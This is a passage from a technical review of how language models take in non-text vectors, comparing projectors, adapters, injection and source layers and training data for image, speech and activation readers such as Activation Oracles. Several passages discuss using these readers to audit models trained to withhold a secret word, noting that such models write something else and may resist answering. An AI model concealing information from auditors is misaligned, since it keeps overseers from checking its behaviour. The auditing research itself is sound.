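The reason is that visual and text vectors pass through the same feed-forward networks. Each network ends in a matrix that favours a few output directions, and it pushes every vector towards them, whatever the vector contains. Suppose the main direction of the visual outputs lies within an angle $\theta_X$ of such a favoured direction, and that of the text outputs within $\theta_Y$. Wang and colleagues prove that then

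$$\sigma_1 \ge \cos(\theta_X + \theta_Y)$$

If both angles are 20 degrees, the score is at least 0.77. This bound holds whether or not the picture is related to the text.

A better score that has been proposed is the gap between the largest cosine and the second largest, $\sigma_1 - \sigma_2$. Noise tends to match the text in only one direction, so its gap is large, and in all 13 models it was larger than the gap for the right picture. The gap for an irrelevant picture was in between, yet accuracy with an irrelevant picture was 36 percent, slightly below the 39 percent with noise. The score therefore detects only whether the vectors have the structure of a picture, not whether the picture helps with the question.

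This criticism does not apply to Krojer and colleagues' result at the input, because the visual tokens there have not yet passed through any layer of the language model. Resemblance in deeper layers is weaker evidence. An activation inserted into a reader may likewise come to look like text simply because it has passed through the reader, so a similarity score cannot show that the reader uses it.

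### Aiming deeper and entering deeper

If visual tokens naturally resemble text vectors from the middle layers, it might help to match the projector's output to those vectors. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, could test this easily because they calculate a projector from summary statistics instead of training it. The calculation gives visual tokens roughly the same average and spread as a chosen set of text vectors. For that set, they tried word embeddings and text vectors taken after four and eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

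After the usual second stage, which also trains the language model, the average score on 16 benchmarks was 52.5 with word embeddings as the target, and 52.3 and 52.0 with the other two targets. A projector trained on 558,000 captioned images scored 51.3, and one with random weights scored 51.4. The differences between the three targets are about the size of the statistical uncertainty, and the comparison covers only one pair of models. The good result for random weights also suggests that the second stage can make up for a poor start in this pair.

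In all of these runs the visual tokens still entered at the input layer, and only the statistics they were made to match changed. Gröger and colleagues took the idea from trained projectors that insert visual tokens into deeper layers. Another alternative is cross-attention, which adds blocks inside the language model that attend directly to the image encoder's output. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B works this way, and it lost five points in the test of factual recall, far fewer than the LLaVA models. But Pixtral-12B, which has an ordinary projector, also lost five, so the result doesn't show that inserting visual information deeper helps.

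### The injection layer for activations

An untrained reader does not correct any mismatch in form. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reran Ghandeharioun and colleagues' Patchscopes on activations from the end of short texts, and asked about the gist of each text and one detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, Patchscopes scored at best 0.027 for Llama-3.1-8B, with activations from layer 21, and 0.017 for Mistral-Small-24B, with activations from layer 4. An AO trained on the same texts reached 0.423 and 0.496. The Patchscopes scores are so close to zero that the wide gap between its best source layers is almost no evidence about depth.

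Trained readers usually take the activation at an early layer. Pan and colleagues found that inserting it after the first layer worked best for their LatentQA reader. Many papers call this point "layer 0", but others use that name for the embeddings. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that the second layer might suit LoRA better, because the added matrices could work more easily at a point further from the embeddings.

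They compared the two positions in three models. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training loss was the same at both. For Llama-3.3-70B, inserting after the second layer gave about 10 percent lower training loss, and inserting after the first gave scores 1 to 11 percent worse on three evaluations. They ran these evaluations only on Llama, so a small difference in the other two models could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, they compared only two neighbouring layers at the bottom of an 80-layer model and did not test insertion halfway up, where the form of the activation would match.

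The researchers who retrained AOs on Qwen3-8B suspect that NLA-style insertion, which puts vectors in place of the embeddings, did worse partly because of the layer. They think the first layer changes its input drastically while later layers change it gradually, so a vector inserted after the first layer is already in roughly the right format. This would also explain why choosing between the first and second layer made no difference to training loss in the smaller models.

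A trained adapter can remove this disadvantage. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a reader whose adapter turns one activation into 64 soft tokens placed among the embeddings. When the reader and target model were both Qwen3-4B, its answers to questions about the target's text scored 0.344 for similarity in meaning to the correct answers, against 0.234 for an AO and 0.327 for a LatentQA reader. With Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, the scores were 0.379, 0.362 and 0.370, in the same order. The readers differ in much more than the injection layer, and the adapter has about 240 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't show which layer is best. It does show that inserting at the embeddings can work if an adapter translates the activation first.

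### The source layer

Karvonen and colleagues trained their AOs on activations from 25, 50 and 75 percent of the target model's depth. On yes-or-no questions about a text, the AOs did about equally well with activations from all three depths, and from 33 and 66 percent, which were not used in training. They did much worse at 0 and 10 percent. This may be because early activations contain less of the relevant information, or because these depths are outside the range used in training. The experiment cannot separate the two causes.

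Depth mattered more when the target model had to keep a secret. On three tests of such models, including the Taboo players, activations from 50 percent depth gave better results than those from 75 percent. Pan and colleagues had also found that the middle of the model worked best.

In other work, later layers tended to give better results. Zhao and colleagues took activations from six depths of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B and trained readers to write out the original text. Recovery generally improved with depth, and the last layer gave the best results for both models when the reader was built on the target model. For some kinds of text, however, recovery stopped improving at intermediate layers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports a similar test on Qwen3-4B, where layer 27 of 36 was slightly ahead on word-level scores.

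The best depth also depends on the reader. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the older methods on their texts, an AO for Mistral-Small-24B worked best with layer 19 of 40, while a LatentQA reader for the same model worked best with the last layer.

All these text-recovery tests use a single activation from the end of the text, and each further layer lets attention bring more information about earlier words to that position. But late layers also prepare the next word, and a model that has learned to withhold a secret will write something else. This may explain why recovering a text favors later layers than finding a secret does. If so, a researcher who picks the source layer by how well a reader recovers text will tend to choose one that is too late for finding what a model conceals.

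Giving the reader several layers at once makes the choice of layer less critical. In the experiments that retrained AOs on Qwen3-8B, the best single layer was layer 22, at about 62 percent of the depth. Giving the reader layers 21 to 25 together improved the results further, most of all in tests that compare a fine-tuned model with its original. However, the longer input slows training, and most of the benefit came from choosing a single layer at around 65 percent of the depth. This is unsurprising because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so activations from neighbouring layers share most of their content.

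### How far the choice matters after training

Training makes the choice of injection layer matter much less, at least among the lowest layers. The largest difference in the AO comparison was 11 percent, which is small compared with the gap between trained and untrained readers. The reader's weights, or an adapter in front of them, can learn to handle a vector in an unusual form.

The LLaVA models show that this adaptation can be incomplete. They were trained on pictures and could name what was in them, but they still recalled fewer facts about it. An activation reader might likewise identify what an activation is about but fail on a question that requires further knowledge. This risk is probably smaller for activations from the target model's middle layers than for those from its very early layers, because by the middle layers the model may already have added facts to the activation.

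The source layer still matters because training the reader cannot restore information that the layer does not contain. AOs answered familiar kinds of question equally well at several depths, but this did not hold for questions about secrets. In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know the answer in advance and so can't choose the best layer by checking which one gives it. The auditor can ask the same question about activations from several depths, but if the answers differ, text-recovery scores are a poor guide to which one to believe.

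## How much machinery to put between the vector and the model

Designers can put anything from a single multiplication to a small transformer between the source and the language model. A larger module can correct more complicated differences between the two formats, but it can also memorize its training examples or learn what answers usually look like without using the vector. In image models, the choice has mostly made little difference. For activations, adding one constant vector to every input accounts for most of the improvement in training loss, but much of that improvement may be unrelated to reading the activation.

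### The options

Let $h$ be the incoming vector and $f(h)$ the vector the language model receives. The counts in the table assume both have 4,096 entries, the width of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Design | Formula | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Scale only | $f(h) = \alpha h$ | 1 |
| Scale plus bias | $f(h) = \alpha h + b$ | 4,097 |
| Scale, bias and low-rank term | $f(h) = \alpha h + UV^\top h + b$ | 528,385 at rank 64 |
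| Full linear map | $f(h) = Wh + b$ | 16.8 million |
| Two-layer perceptron (MLP) | $f(h) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ | 33.6 million |

The bias $b$ shifts every vector by the same amount. The low-rank term reduces $h$ to $r$ numbers, $V^\top h$, and expands these to full width, so it can respond to only $r$ directions. A full matrix $W$ can map any direction to any other. In the MLP, $\phi$ is usually GELU, which passes large positive entries and suppresses negative ones. Without $\phi$, the MLP's two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

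A Q-Former is larger still, and its designers built it for sources that supply many vectors. An activation reader may receive only one. The Q-Former in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* therefore starts by turning $h$ into $M$ context vectors, the rows of $C$. A set of $n$ learned queries, the rows of $Q$, then gathers information from them. With one attention head and without normalization, the steps are

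$$C = \mathrm{reshape}(W_c h + b_c), \qquad Q' = Q + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(QW_q)(CW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) C W_v W_o$$

A feed-forward network follows, the block can repeat, and the final $n$ rows become soft tokens. The default version has 8 context vectors and 64 queries. The soft tokens can't contain anything that $h$ did not, though they may be easier for the language model to use.

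### Projectors for images and speech

LLaVA's projector was a single matrix. LLaVA-1.5 replaced it with a two-layer MLP, which is now a common default. Gröger and colleagues cite two earlier results that made the projector look unimportant. *MM1* (McKinzie et al., 2024) found that image resolution and the mixture of training data matter more than the projector's design. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti et al., 2024) found that skipping the projector-only training stage can improve the final model.

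Speech systems also work with quite different projectors. Ma and colleagues' two-layer network turns half a minute of speech into 300 soft tokens, while Tang and colleagues' Q-Former turns it into 88. The two systems also differ in their encoders, their tasks and whether the language model is tuned, so we can't rank the projectors by their results. But they do show that one job of a large projector in speech and images is to shorten a long sequence, which a reader of a single activation doesn't need to do.

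### A projector computed from means and covariances

The projector that Gröger and colleagues calculate instead of training is called PORTAL. It needs a sample of image vectors and the language model's embedding table, but no captions. For each of the two sets it computes the mean $\mu$, the 512 directions in which the vectors vary most (the columns of $V$), and the spread $\sigma$ along each direction. With $s$ for the image vectors and $t$ for the word embeddings, the projector is

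$$W = V_t\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right)V_s^\top, \qquad b = \mu_t - W\mu_s$$

The map first uses $V_s^\top$ to find a patch's position along each image direction. The middle term then rescales that position, and $V_t$ places it along the corresponding direction of the word embeddings. For example, if the image vectors have a spread of 10 along their first direction and the embeddings have a spread of 0.1 along theirs, a patch that lies 20 from the image mean in that direction lands 0.2 from the embedding mean. In the two-layer version, this map is the first layer and the second layer starts as the identity matrix. The computation uses 1,024 unlabelled images and takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

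PORTAL also solves the problem of vector length, because its visual tokens start out no longer, on average, than word embeddings. But it pairs directions only by their rank in variance, matching the direction in which image vectors vary most with the direction in which embeddings vary most, regardless of what they represent. Nothing in the formula would bring a picture of a dog close to the word "dog".

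Across seven pairs of image encoder and language model, PORTAL's average score was between 96 and 106 percent of that of a projector trained on 558,000 captioned images, and it was higher in three of the pairs. All pairs had the same second training stage of 665,000 examples. A projector with random weights came within 1 percent of the trained one in three pairs, but its score fell to 82.5 percent of the trained projector's in the worst case.

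So the second stage can often make up for a poor start, not only in the pair described earlier. We can infer little from this about a language model with fixed weights, which presumably could not make sense of image directions paired by rank.

The same experiments compare projectors of different sizes. The table gives average scores for Llama-3.2-1B with a single matrix, a two-layer MLP, and the C-Abstractor. The C-Abstractor has 120 million parameters, and it also mixes neighbouring patches and reduces the number of visual tokens from 576 to 144.

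| Projector | Trained on captions first | Random start | PORTAL start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 39.9 | 37.6 | 44.7 |
| Two-layer MLP | 41.6 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| C-Abstractor | 43.0 | 41.5 | 42.9 |

Larger projectors score higher with ordinary training, but with a PORTAL start the order reverses and the single matrix scores highest. The larger projectors may have scored higher in the first column because they recover more easily from a poor start, rather than because the task needs their capacity.

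PORTAL is weakest at reading text in pictures, such as scanned documents and charts. It scored below the trained projector on these tasks in four of the seven pairs, and with Qwen2.5-7B the score on scanned documents dropped from 23.0 to 18.9. Gröger and colleagues suspect that means and covariances miss the fine spatial arrangement of letters. If so, scores should fall for every pair, but the other three improved, and the average over all seven was 102 percent of the trained result. The smallest models, which could barely read documents to begin with, raised that average a lot.

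They also offer a reason why matching means and covariances might be enough. Attention responds to directions, so what matters is how widely the directions of the visual tokens spread. Let $\omega$ be the standard deviation of the cosine between two tokens. For tokens of equal length with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$,

$$\omega^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}$$

and PORTAL controls $\Sigma$. Across many images, it lowered $\omega$ from 0.23 to about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for word embeddings. Within a single image, however, $\omega$ hardly moved from its original 0.25. The language model attends to one image at a time in these tests, so the change across images is probably not what makes PORTAL work.

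### Adapters for activations

Unlike an image vector, an activation comes from a language model, whose layers may share a format, as Chen and colleagues supposed. If they do, a direction that stands for "dog" in the middle of the model should mean something similar near the bottom. An adapter that preserves directions can use this correspondence, which an adapter that rearranges them would have to rebuild.

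Pepper and colleagues tested the whole range of linear adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the model's weights fixed. Each adapter took as input the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature from layer 19, and its output replaced the embedding of a placeholder in a prompt that asked what the placeholder meant. They trained the adapters to raise the probability of a short label that another language model had written for the feature. The table gives the loss per token on held-out features and the typical probability of the correct token that this loss implies.

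| Adapter | Trained numbers | Held-out loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 | 0.8% |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 | 1.1% |
| Scale plus bias | 4,097 | 1.79 | 17% |
| Scale, bias and rank-4 term | 37,000 | 1.69 | 18% |
| Scale, bias and rank-64 term | 528,000 | 1.62 | 20% |
| Rank-4 term and bias, no scaled copy | 37,000 | 2.00 | 14% |
| Full linear map | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 17% |

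Removing the scaled copy of $h$ from the rank-4 adapter raised the loss from 1.69 to 2.00. One would expect this if the residual stream keeps some of its format from layer to layer, since $\alpha h$ preserves every direction and a rank-4 term discards nearly all of them.

The full map reached a loss of only 0.64 on the training features because it had memorized them, but it did no better than far smaller adapters on new features. A matrix with 16.8 million weights can come close to storing a separate answer for each feature when its inputs point in thousands of different directions.

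### What the bias contributes

Adding the bias lowered the loss by 2.75, about 85 percent of the total reduction of 3.2. But the bias is the same for every activation, so it cannot carry information about a particular one.

Much of the gain may come from style. Without training, the model answers the question about meaning with a dictionary-style definition, such as "a small hill or mound of earth" for a feature that responds to event-handling code. The labels are worded quite differently, and many start with phrases like "references to". A constant vector can push the model towards that wording and lower the loss on every label, even if the model learns nothing about the feature.

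The drop in loss can be split in two. Let $L(b)$ be the loss of an adapter that outputs only a trained constant and ignores $h$. Then

$$L(\alpha h) - L(\alpha h + b) = \big[L(\alpha h) - L(b)\big] + \big[L(b) - L(\alpha h + b)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from knowing how labels are worded. The second is what the activation adds once the wording is known, and only this measures reading. Pepper and colleagues report the sum but not $L(b)$, so we can't tell from the loss figures how much of the 2.75 is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared correct with shuffled summaries to choose an injection scale, and that comparison comes much closer to measuring the second bracket.

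Two further experiments isolate the bias by giving a scale-plus-bias adapter a zero vector, so that it outputs only the bias. With an adapter trained on feature labels, the model produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", a typical but generic label. With one trained on encyclopedia topics, it produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Both descriptions are fluent, and the second is quite specific, although the model had received no activation.

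In the other experiment, the adapter was trained on labels written in capital letters, then given feature directions at increasing scales, so that the feature gradually outweighed the bias. At a scale of 0.5, every description was in capitals, but only 13 percent of the texts written to match the descriptions activated the feature. At 2.1, 80 percent of descriptions were in capitals and 43 percent of the texts activated the feature. At 5.5, the capitals had almost disappeared and only 25 percent of the texts activated it. The bias supplies the form of the description, while the content comes from the feature and is most accurate when the bias still has some influence.

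The clearest evidence that the bias helps the model read activations comes from a second kind of input. Pepper and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 encyclopedia topics and subtracted the average activation from each resulting activation. A description counted as correct if a separate text-matching model ranked the right topic first out of all 49,637. Llama's success rate was 1.3 percent without training and 79 percent with a trained scale and bias. Both methods had six attempts at different scales, so a better choice of scale cannot explain the difference. The bias is the same for every topic, so it could not identify the right one by itself. The information was already in the activation, and the bias got the frozen model to use it, much as a clearer instruction might.

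A single scale-plus-bias adapter trained on features from all 32 layers did slightly better on the feature test than a separate adapter for each layer, with a success rate of 65.7 percent compared with 64.7 percent. If the bias mainly corrected a mismatch between one layer's format and the embeddings, each layer should have benefited from its own adapter.

The low-rank term reduced the loss but did not consistently improve the descriptions. On the same family of features, the success rate was 44.6 percent with the term and 46.1 percent without it. On features from a different autoencoder, it was 42 percent with the term and 52 percent without it. The low-rank version did slightly better when a judge used the descriptions to recognize texts that activate the feature. The choice of adapter therefore depends on what the descriptions are for, and the loss is a poor basis for choosing.

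### When a full matrix wins, and what it costs

Larger adapters were clearly better on the encyclopedia topics. The table shows how often each adapter led to the correct topic, using the best of six scales.

| Model | Scale plus bias | With rank-64 term | Full linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | not reported | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 74% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 51% | 53% |

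A scale and a bias, which together amount to a few thousand numbers, are nearly enough for Llama but far from enough for Qwen, so the claim that they suffice is partly specific to Llama.

Pepper and colleagues explain why the full map overfits on features but not on topics. More than 90 percent of the variation among topic vectors lies in about 200 directions, so the map effectively uses only about 0.8 million of its weights (200 × 4,096) on topics. Feature directions fill nearly the whole space. The two datasets also differ in the number of labels per vector, but that does not explain the difference in overfitting. The full map still overfitted on features with six labels each and still did not overfit on topics with one.

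The full map lost its advantage when it was tested on a different kind of vector. After training on topics, it succeeded 22 percent of the time on one set of SAE features, while Llama with no adapter training succeeded 30 percent of the time. A scale and a bias trained on the same topics reached 39 percent. The full map had learned a useful transformation for the 200 directions that matter for topics, but its effect on the other directions was unhelpful.

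The paper's Gemma figures don't really support its conclusion that simple adapters carry over better in that model too. Adapters trained on topics succeeded on Gemma's features 17.1 percent of the time with a scale and a bias, 16.5 percent with a full map and 26.1 percent with a low-rank term, while the untrained method succeeded 28.5 percent of the time. In both models, an adapter works best on the kind of vector it was trained on. That is awkward for auditing, because the activations of most interest come from situations that nobody has labelled.

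One test did use ordinary activations, taken from 500 incomplete statements such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which the model completed correctly without writing down the intermediate step, in this case Plato. A scale-plus-bias adapter trained on topics produced the intermediate name for 91 percent of the prompts, compared with 56 percent for the untrained method and 66 percent for an adapter trained on features. But the test sampled ten descriptions at each of 32 layers and 20 positions, so each method had 6,400 chances per prompt, and a single match was enough. On prompts where both the trained and the untrained method succeeded, only about 4 percent of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the name. A reader that recovered only the book's title could also have supplied Plato from its own knowledge.

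### Larger adapters in front of a tuned reader

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests adapters of 100 million parameters or more, a range that starts where the experiments of Pepper and colleagues stop. The reader, Qwen3-4B, also had trained LoRA matrices, and the activations came from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. Because the two models differ in width and format, the adapter has more to do than when a model reads its own activations.

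| Adapter | Adapter parameters | LoRA parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 64 soft tokens, no bottleneck | 860 million | 132 million | 1.674 |
| MLP, 128 soft tokens | 1,044 million | 132 million | 1.741 |
| Q-Former, 1 block | 163 million | 33 million | 1.682 |
| Q-Former, 4 blocks | 399 million | 33 million | 1.686 |
| Q-Former, 4 blocks, 16 context vectors | 483 million | 33 million | 1.676 |
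| Q-Former, 2 blocks | 241 million | 132 million | 1.639 |

Making the Q-Former four times as deep didn't lower the loss. The best result came from a medium-sized Q-Former with four times as many LoRA parameters, and the paper infers that extra capacity is more useful in the reader than in the adapter.

The evidence for that inference is weak. According to the paper's appendix, the runs also differ in learning rates and other settings. And all the MLP runs had the larger LoRA, yet none did better than 1.67. If LoRA capacity were the deciding factor, they should have benefited too. The experiments do show that adding depth to a Q-Former helps little, but not where to put the parameters instead.

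A blind control tells us more about what the tuned weights learn. It removed the adapter's soft tokens and kept only the LoRA matrices. The reader still did much better than an untuned model on questions about a text's sentiment or subject, but it remained weak on specific facts, which it needed the activation to answer. The LoRA matrices had learned the usual answers to questions about sentiment and subject, which is also part of what the bias learns when the model is frozen.

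Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may have seen only a slight gain from a learned affine map because they also trained the reader's weights, which could learn the expected form of a description without the map's bias term.

### Whether to tune the language model

In Gröger and colleagues' experiments, the projector's starting point hardly mattered once the language model was tuned. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, tried keeping the language model fixed and training only the projector. Their inputs were 3D objects, each represented by 8,192 coloured points, which an encoder turned into 513 vectors. The projector, a three-layer MLP, passed these vectors to Llama-3.1-8B or one of two Qwen3.5 models. For each language model, they trained one system with the model's weights fixed and one with LoRA, both for 16 hours on a single GPU.

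The systems with a frozen language model named objects more accurately at most checkpoints, though some differences were negligible. Part of this advantage came from processing about twice as many examples in the same time. At equal numbers of examples, they did better on one collection of objects and worse on another.

Joint training also made the language models worse, to varying degrees, at tasks they could already do, as measured on benchmarks of language, vision and spatial reasoning. Switching off the LoRA matrices restores the original language model, but the projector had come to depend on the altered weights, so scores on 3D objects then generally fell below those of the systems trained with a frozen model.

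This result may not generalize far, because the encoder had already been trained to match 3D objects with pictures and text, so its output was close to language, and because naming or describing an object is a fairly simple task. Pepper and colleagues made a similar comparison for activations by training small LoRA readers on their own two datasets. The LoRA reader found the right topic for 82 percent of vectors, and a frozen model with a full linear map did so for 83 percent. On features, LoRA was slightly ahead, with a success rate of 62 percent against 59 percent for a frozen model with a scale and a bias. These tests all used a single question about the vector's meaning. No one has yet tested whether a frozen model can answer the wide range of questions that an Activation Oracle is trained for.

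Drift probably matters less for an activation reader than for an image model, because the reader is used only to explain activations and the target model keeps its original weights. It would matter if the reader lost knowledge it needs to interpret an activation.

Pepper and colleagues object to tuning for a different reason. If a model has an advantage in interpreting its own states, changing the reader's weights may lose some of that advantage, because every change makes the reader less like the model it interprets. They also point out that millions of tuned weights can learn spurious patterns that a scale and a bias cannot represent. The second argument is stronger, given how well the LoRA matrices answered some questions with no activation. But a small adapter doesn't prevent invention either, because the frozen language model behind it can still make up a plausible description, as it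 did in the answer about the Russian composer.

The first argument depends on whether such an advantage exists. Even if it does, an exact match between reader and subject is not always desirable. For example, a model trained to play Taboo has learned to withhold its secret word, so it helps that an Activation Oracle is a copy of the model from before that training. An auditor who freezes the reader still has to decide which version of the model to freeze, and the version closest to the subject may have learned not to answer.

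## How much data is needed, and how varied

A language model that takes vectors as input needs training data to bring the vectors into a range it can use and to learn to answer questions about them. For images, bringing the vectors into range takes little data. Learning to answer questions depends on the variety of the data as well as the amount. After long training on writing out text, some speech models and some activation readers kept doing so when the user asked for something else.

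### Captions for an image projector

In the usual two-stage recipe for image models, the first stage trains only the projector, on 558,000 captioned images. Gröger and colleagues trained a small model, MobileLLaMA-1.4B, on eleven fractions of this data, keeping the second stage the same each time. Between 10 and 20 percent of the data, or roughly 56,000 to 112,000 images, gave most of the benefit, and scores levelled off by 30 to 40 percent. Training on a larger collection of 1.2 million images gave no better results, and the average score peaked at 40 percent of that collection. Captions helped most with charts and with text in images.

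A better starting point further reduces the number of captions needed. When the projector for Vicuna-7B started from PORTAL, a projector calculated from means and covariances, the model trained on about 4,000 captions performed as well as one trained on all 558,000.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the first stage only places image vectors in a broad region that suits the language model, and that many different projectors can do this. Their second piece of evidence comes from averaging. They trained two projectors from the same starting weights on different caption collections, A and B, and mixed the results:

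$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,W_A + \alpha\,W_B$$

Every mixture tested had a higher average score than either projector alone, and the equal mixture did best. This suggests that more than a few isolated settings of the weights work, since a mixture halfway between two isolated settings would probably work badly.

Averaging failed for two projectors trained on the same captions from different random starting weights. Each had a captioning score of about 80, but their average scored 0.7. The two projectors may still do much the same thing. Swapping two hidden units in a two-layer network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Different random starts probably put similar units in different places, so averaging would combine unrelated units.

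*Prismatic VLMs* found that skipping the first stage can improve the final model, while *Cambrian-1* (Tong et al., 2024) found that raising the number of captions to 2.5 million helps. Gröger and colleagues use the idea of a broad region to reconcile these findings. They argue that skipping the stage does no harm when the projector already lands in the region, and that extra captions help only until it gets there.

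The first half of this fits their own results, since random starting weights did no harm in some pairs of encoder and language model but a lot of harm in others. The second half fits less well, because their curves level off at around 200,000 captions for one collection and half a million for the other, which leaves a gain at 2.5 million unexplained. Perhaps the extra captions in *Cambrian-1* mostly improved the reading of text in pictures, which took longer to level off than other skills.

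As with PORTAL, all these scores were measured after the second stage, which also trains the language model, so they don't show that 50,000 captions would be enough if the language model's weights were fixed.

### Hours of speech

Speech systems often keep the language model fixed, so the projector must do all the adapting. In *Speech LLMs in Low-Resource Scenarios*, Fong, Matassoni and Brutti (2025) used Ma and colleagues' SLAM-ASR design to transcribe Italian with different amounts of training data. The encoder came from Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, which can also transcribe speech without a separate language model. The table gives the word error rate in percent. The training recordings came from the Common Voice collection, and the tests used both Common Voice and another collection, Fleurs. In the last two columns, the projector was first trained on 200 hours of Spanish.

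| Hours of Italian | Common Voice | Fleurs | Common Voice, Spanish first | Fleurs, Spanish first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.0 | 35.2 | 8.6 | 20.3 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 34.0 | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 20.6 | not reported | not reported |
| 100 | 7.6 | 16.3 | 7.3 | 17.6 |
| 200 | 6.4 | 13.2 | 6.4 | 17.3 |
| Whisper alone | 7.1 | 5.8 | | |

The error was still falling at 252 hours of data, the largest amount tested, where it reached 6.1 percent on Common Voice. The system needed 200 hours to beat Whisper alone on Common Voice, and on Fleurs its error stayed well above Whisper's at every amount tested.

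A projector trained on Spanish and then on 10 hours of Italian did better than one trained on 50 hours of Italian alone, which means that much of what a projector learns is not specific to one language. The benefit of starting from Spanish was gone by 200 hours of Italian, and on Fleurs, starting from Spanish was already a disadvantage by 100 hours.

For Galician, which has far fewer recordings, ten hours of training data gave an error rate of 18.6 percent on Common Voice. Training the projector first on English, Spanish and Italian together reduced the error rate to 13.3 percent, below Whisper's 16.2 percent.

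The source of the recordings mattered as much as their quantity. Nine hours of Italian from Fleurs gave an error of 18.0 percent on the Fleurs test, a lower error than 50 hours from Common Voice gave.

These are small amounts by the standards of the field. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026), for example, uses 960 hours of English as its data-rich case and 20 hours of Tatar as its data-poor one. Systems without a trained encoder need far more data. The model in *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) takes in lightly processed sound and learned from about 64,000 hours of English. When trained on limited public data, this design did notably worse than one that started from a trained encoder.

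A projector has less to learn when the encoder has done more of the processing. By that reasoning, activations should need little data for the first job, because a copy of the model that reads them has already processed them. Pepper and colleagues' results with Llama are consistent with this, since a scale and a bias were nearly enough.

### A speech model that kept transcribing

In the first stage of its training, SALMONN learned only to transcribe speech and caption other sounds. In the second stage, it trained on about 2.3 million examples of twelve tasks, from translation to recognizing a speaker's emotion. The model did these tasks well but could do little else. When asked for something new, such as a story based on a recording, it sometimes responded as if the user had asked for a transcript. Tang and colleagues, who built the model, call this problem task over-fitting.

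More than a quarter of the second-stage examples were questions and answers about speech, sounds or music, so a shortage of questions can't have been the whole problem. Tang and colleagues point to the form of the data. The instructions were simpler than those in the language model's original training, and the answers were less complex and varied. The sound also almost completely determines a transcript, which leaves little for the instruction to decide. They express the problem with Bayes' rule, where $X$ is the sound, $I$ the instruction and $Y$ the answer:

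$$P(Y \mid X, I) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)\;P(I \mid Y, X)}{P(I \mid X)}$$

The term $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of an answer given the sound but no instruction. Suppose training has made a transcript 9,000 times as probable as a story. If an instruction to tell a story is 1,000 times as likely to accompany a story as a transcript, the transcript is still nine times as probable. These numbers are invented, and the network doesn't compute the terms separately, but they show how training can lead a model to transcribe even when it is clearly told to tell a story.

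The remedy was remarkably small. LoRA multiplies its trained change $\Delta W$ by a scaling factor $s$ before adding it to the original weights $W$:

$$W' = W + s\,\Delta W$$

Tang and colleagues trained with $s = 4$. When they lowered $s$ after training, the model could again tell stories and answer new kinds of question, but it became much worse at the tasks it had been trained on. So they had the model write twelve stories about audio clips at the lower setting, set $s$ back to 4, and trained it for twelve steps on one story each. This restored the lost abilities and kept performance on the original tasks competitive. Twelve examples could not have taught the model to tell stories, so the ability must have survived the earlier training on 2.3 million examples.

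### Readers that repeated the text

For an activation reader, the nearest equivalent of transcription is text recovery, in which the reader writes out the words around the position of the activation. The task is attractive because any text already contains the correct answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained readers for Claude Opus 4.6 to write out the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation, using between 16,000 and 3 million sequences. They then trained the readers to answer questions from Pan and colleagues' data.

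On one evaluation, the readers first trained on 2 or 3 million sequences ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the later training on questions had failed to override the earlier habit. This is another case of task over-fitting, but here it occurred even though the training on questions came last.

Text recovery was otherwise good preparation. It often worked about as well as starting from a natural language autoencoder and needed fewer resources. All the readers that started from an autoencoder did better than a reader with no preparation, but training the autoencoder for longer did not steadily improve them. Rewording a question could change a score by 10 percent, so small differences between these readers mean little.

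SALMONN's remedy of lowering $s$ may not transfer directly to an Activation Oracle (AO). In SALMONN, lowering $s$ leaves the Q-Former intact. An AO has no projector, so its LoRA matrices learn both to read the activation and to answer in the expected form, and lowering $s$ would weaken both. A reader with its own adapter would be a better place to try the remedy.

### The Activation Oracle mixture

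Karvonen and colleagues trained their AOs on a mixture of text recovery and questions. One of the mixture's three parts uses Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

| Type of example | Number | Share | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text recovery | 600,000 | 60% | Can you predict the previous 10 tokens? |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 336,000 | 34% | Is this statement true? |
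| Questions about a system prompt | 64,000 | 6% | What is the assistant's tone? |

AOs answer questions even though text recovery makes up most of their training mixture. Mixing the tasks may keep them from learning to ignore the question, as readers trained on text recovery first did. The amount may matter too, since AOs were trained on less than a third as many text-recovery examples as those readers.

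The data also varies within each part. Half of the text for recovery comes from web pages and half from chat logs, and the reader predicts the words after the activation as often as the words before it. For the yes-or-no questions, Karvonen and colleagues took the activation from a random position near the end of the text, because always using the same position made the reader brittle. They also had a language model write about 20 wordings of each question.

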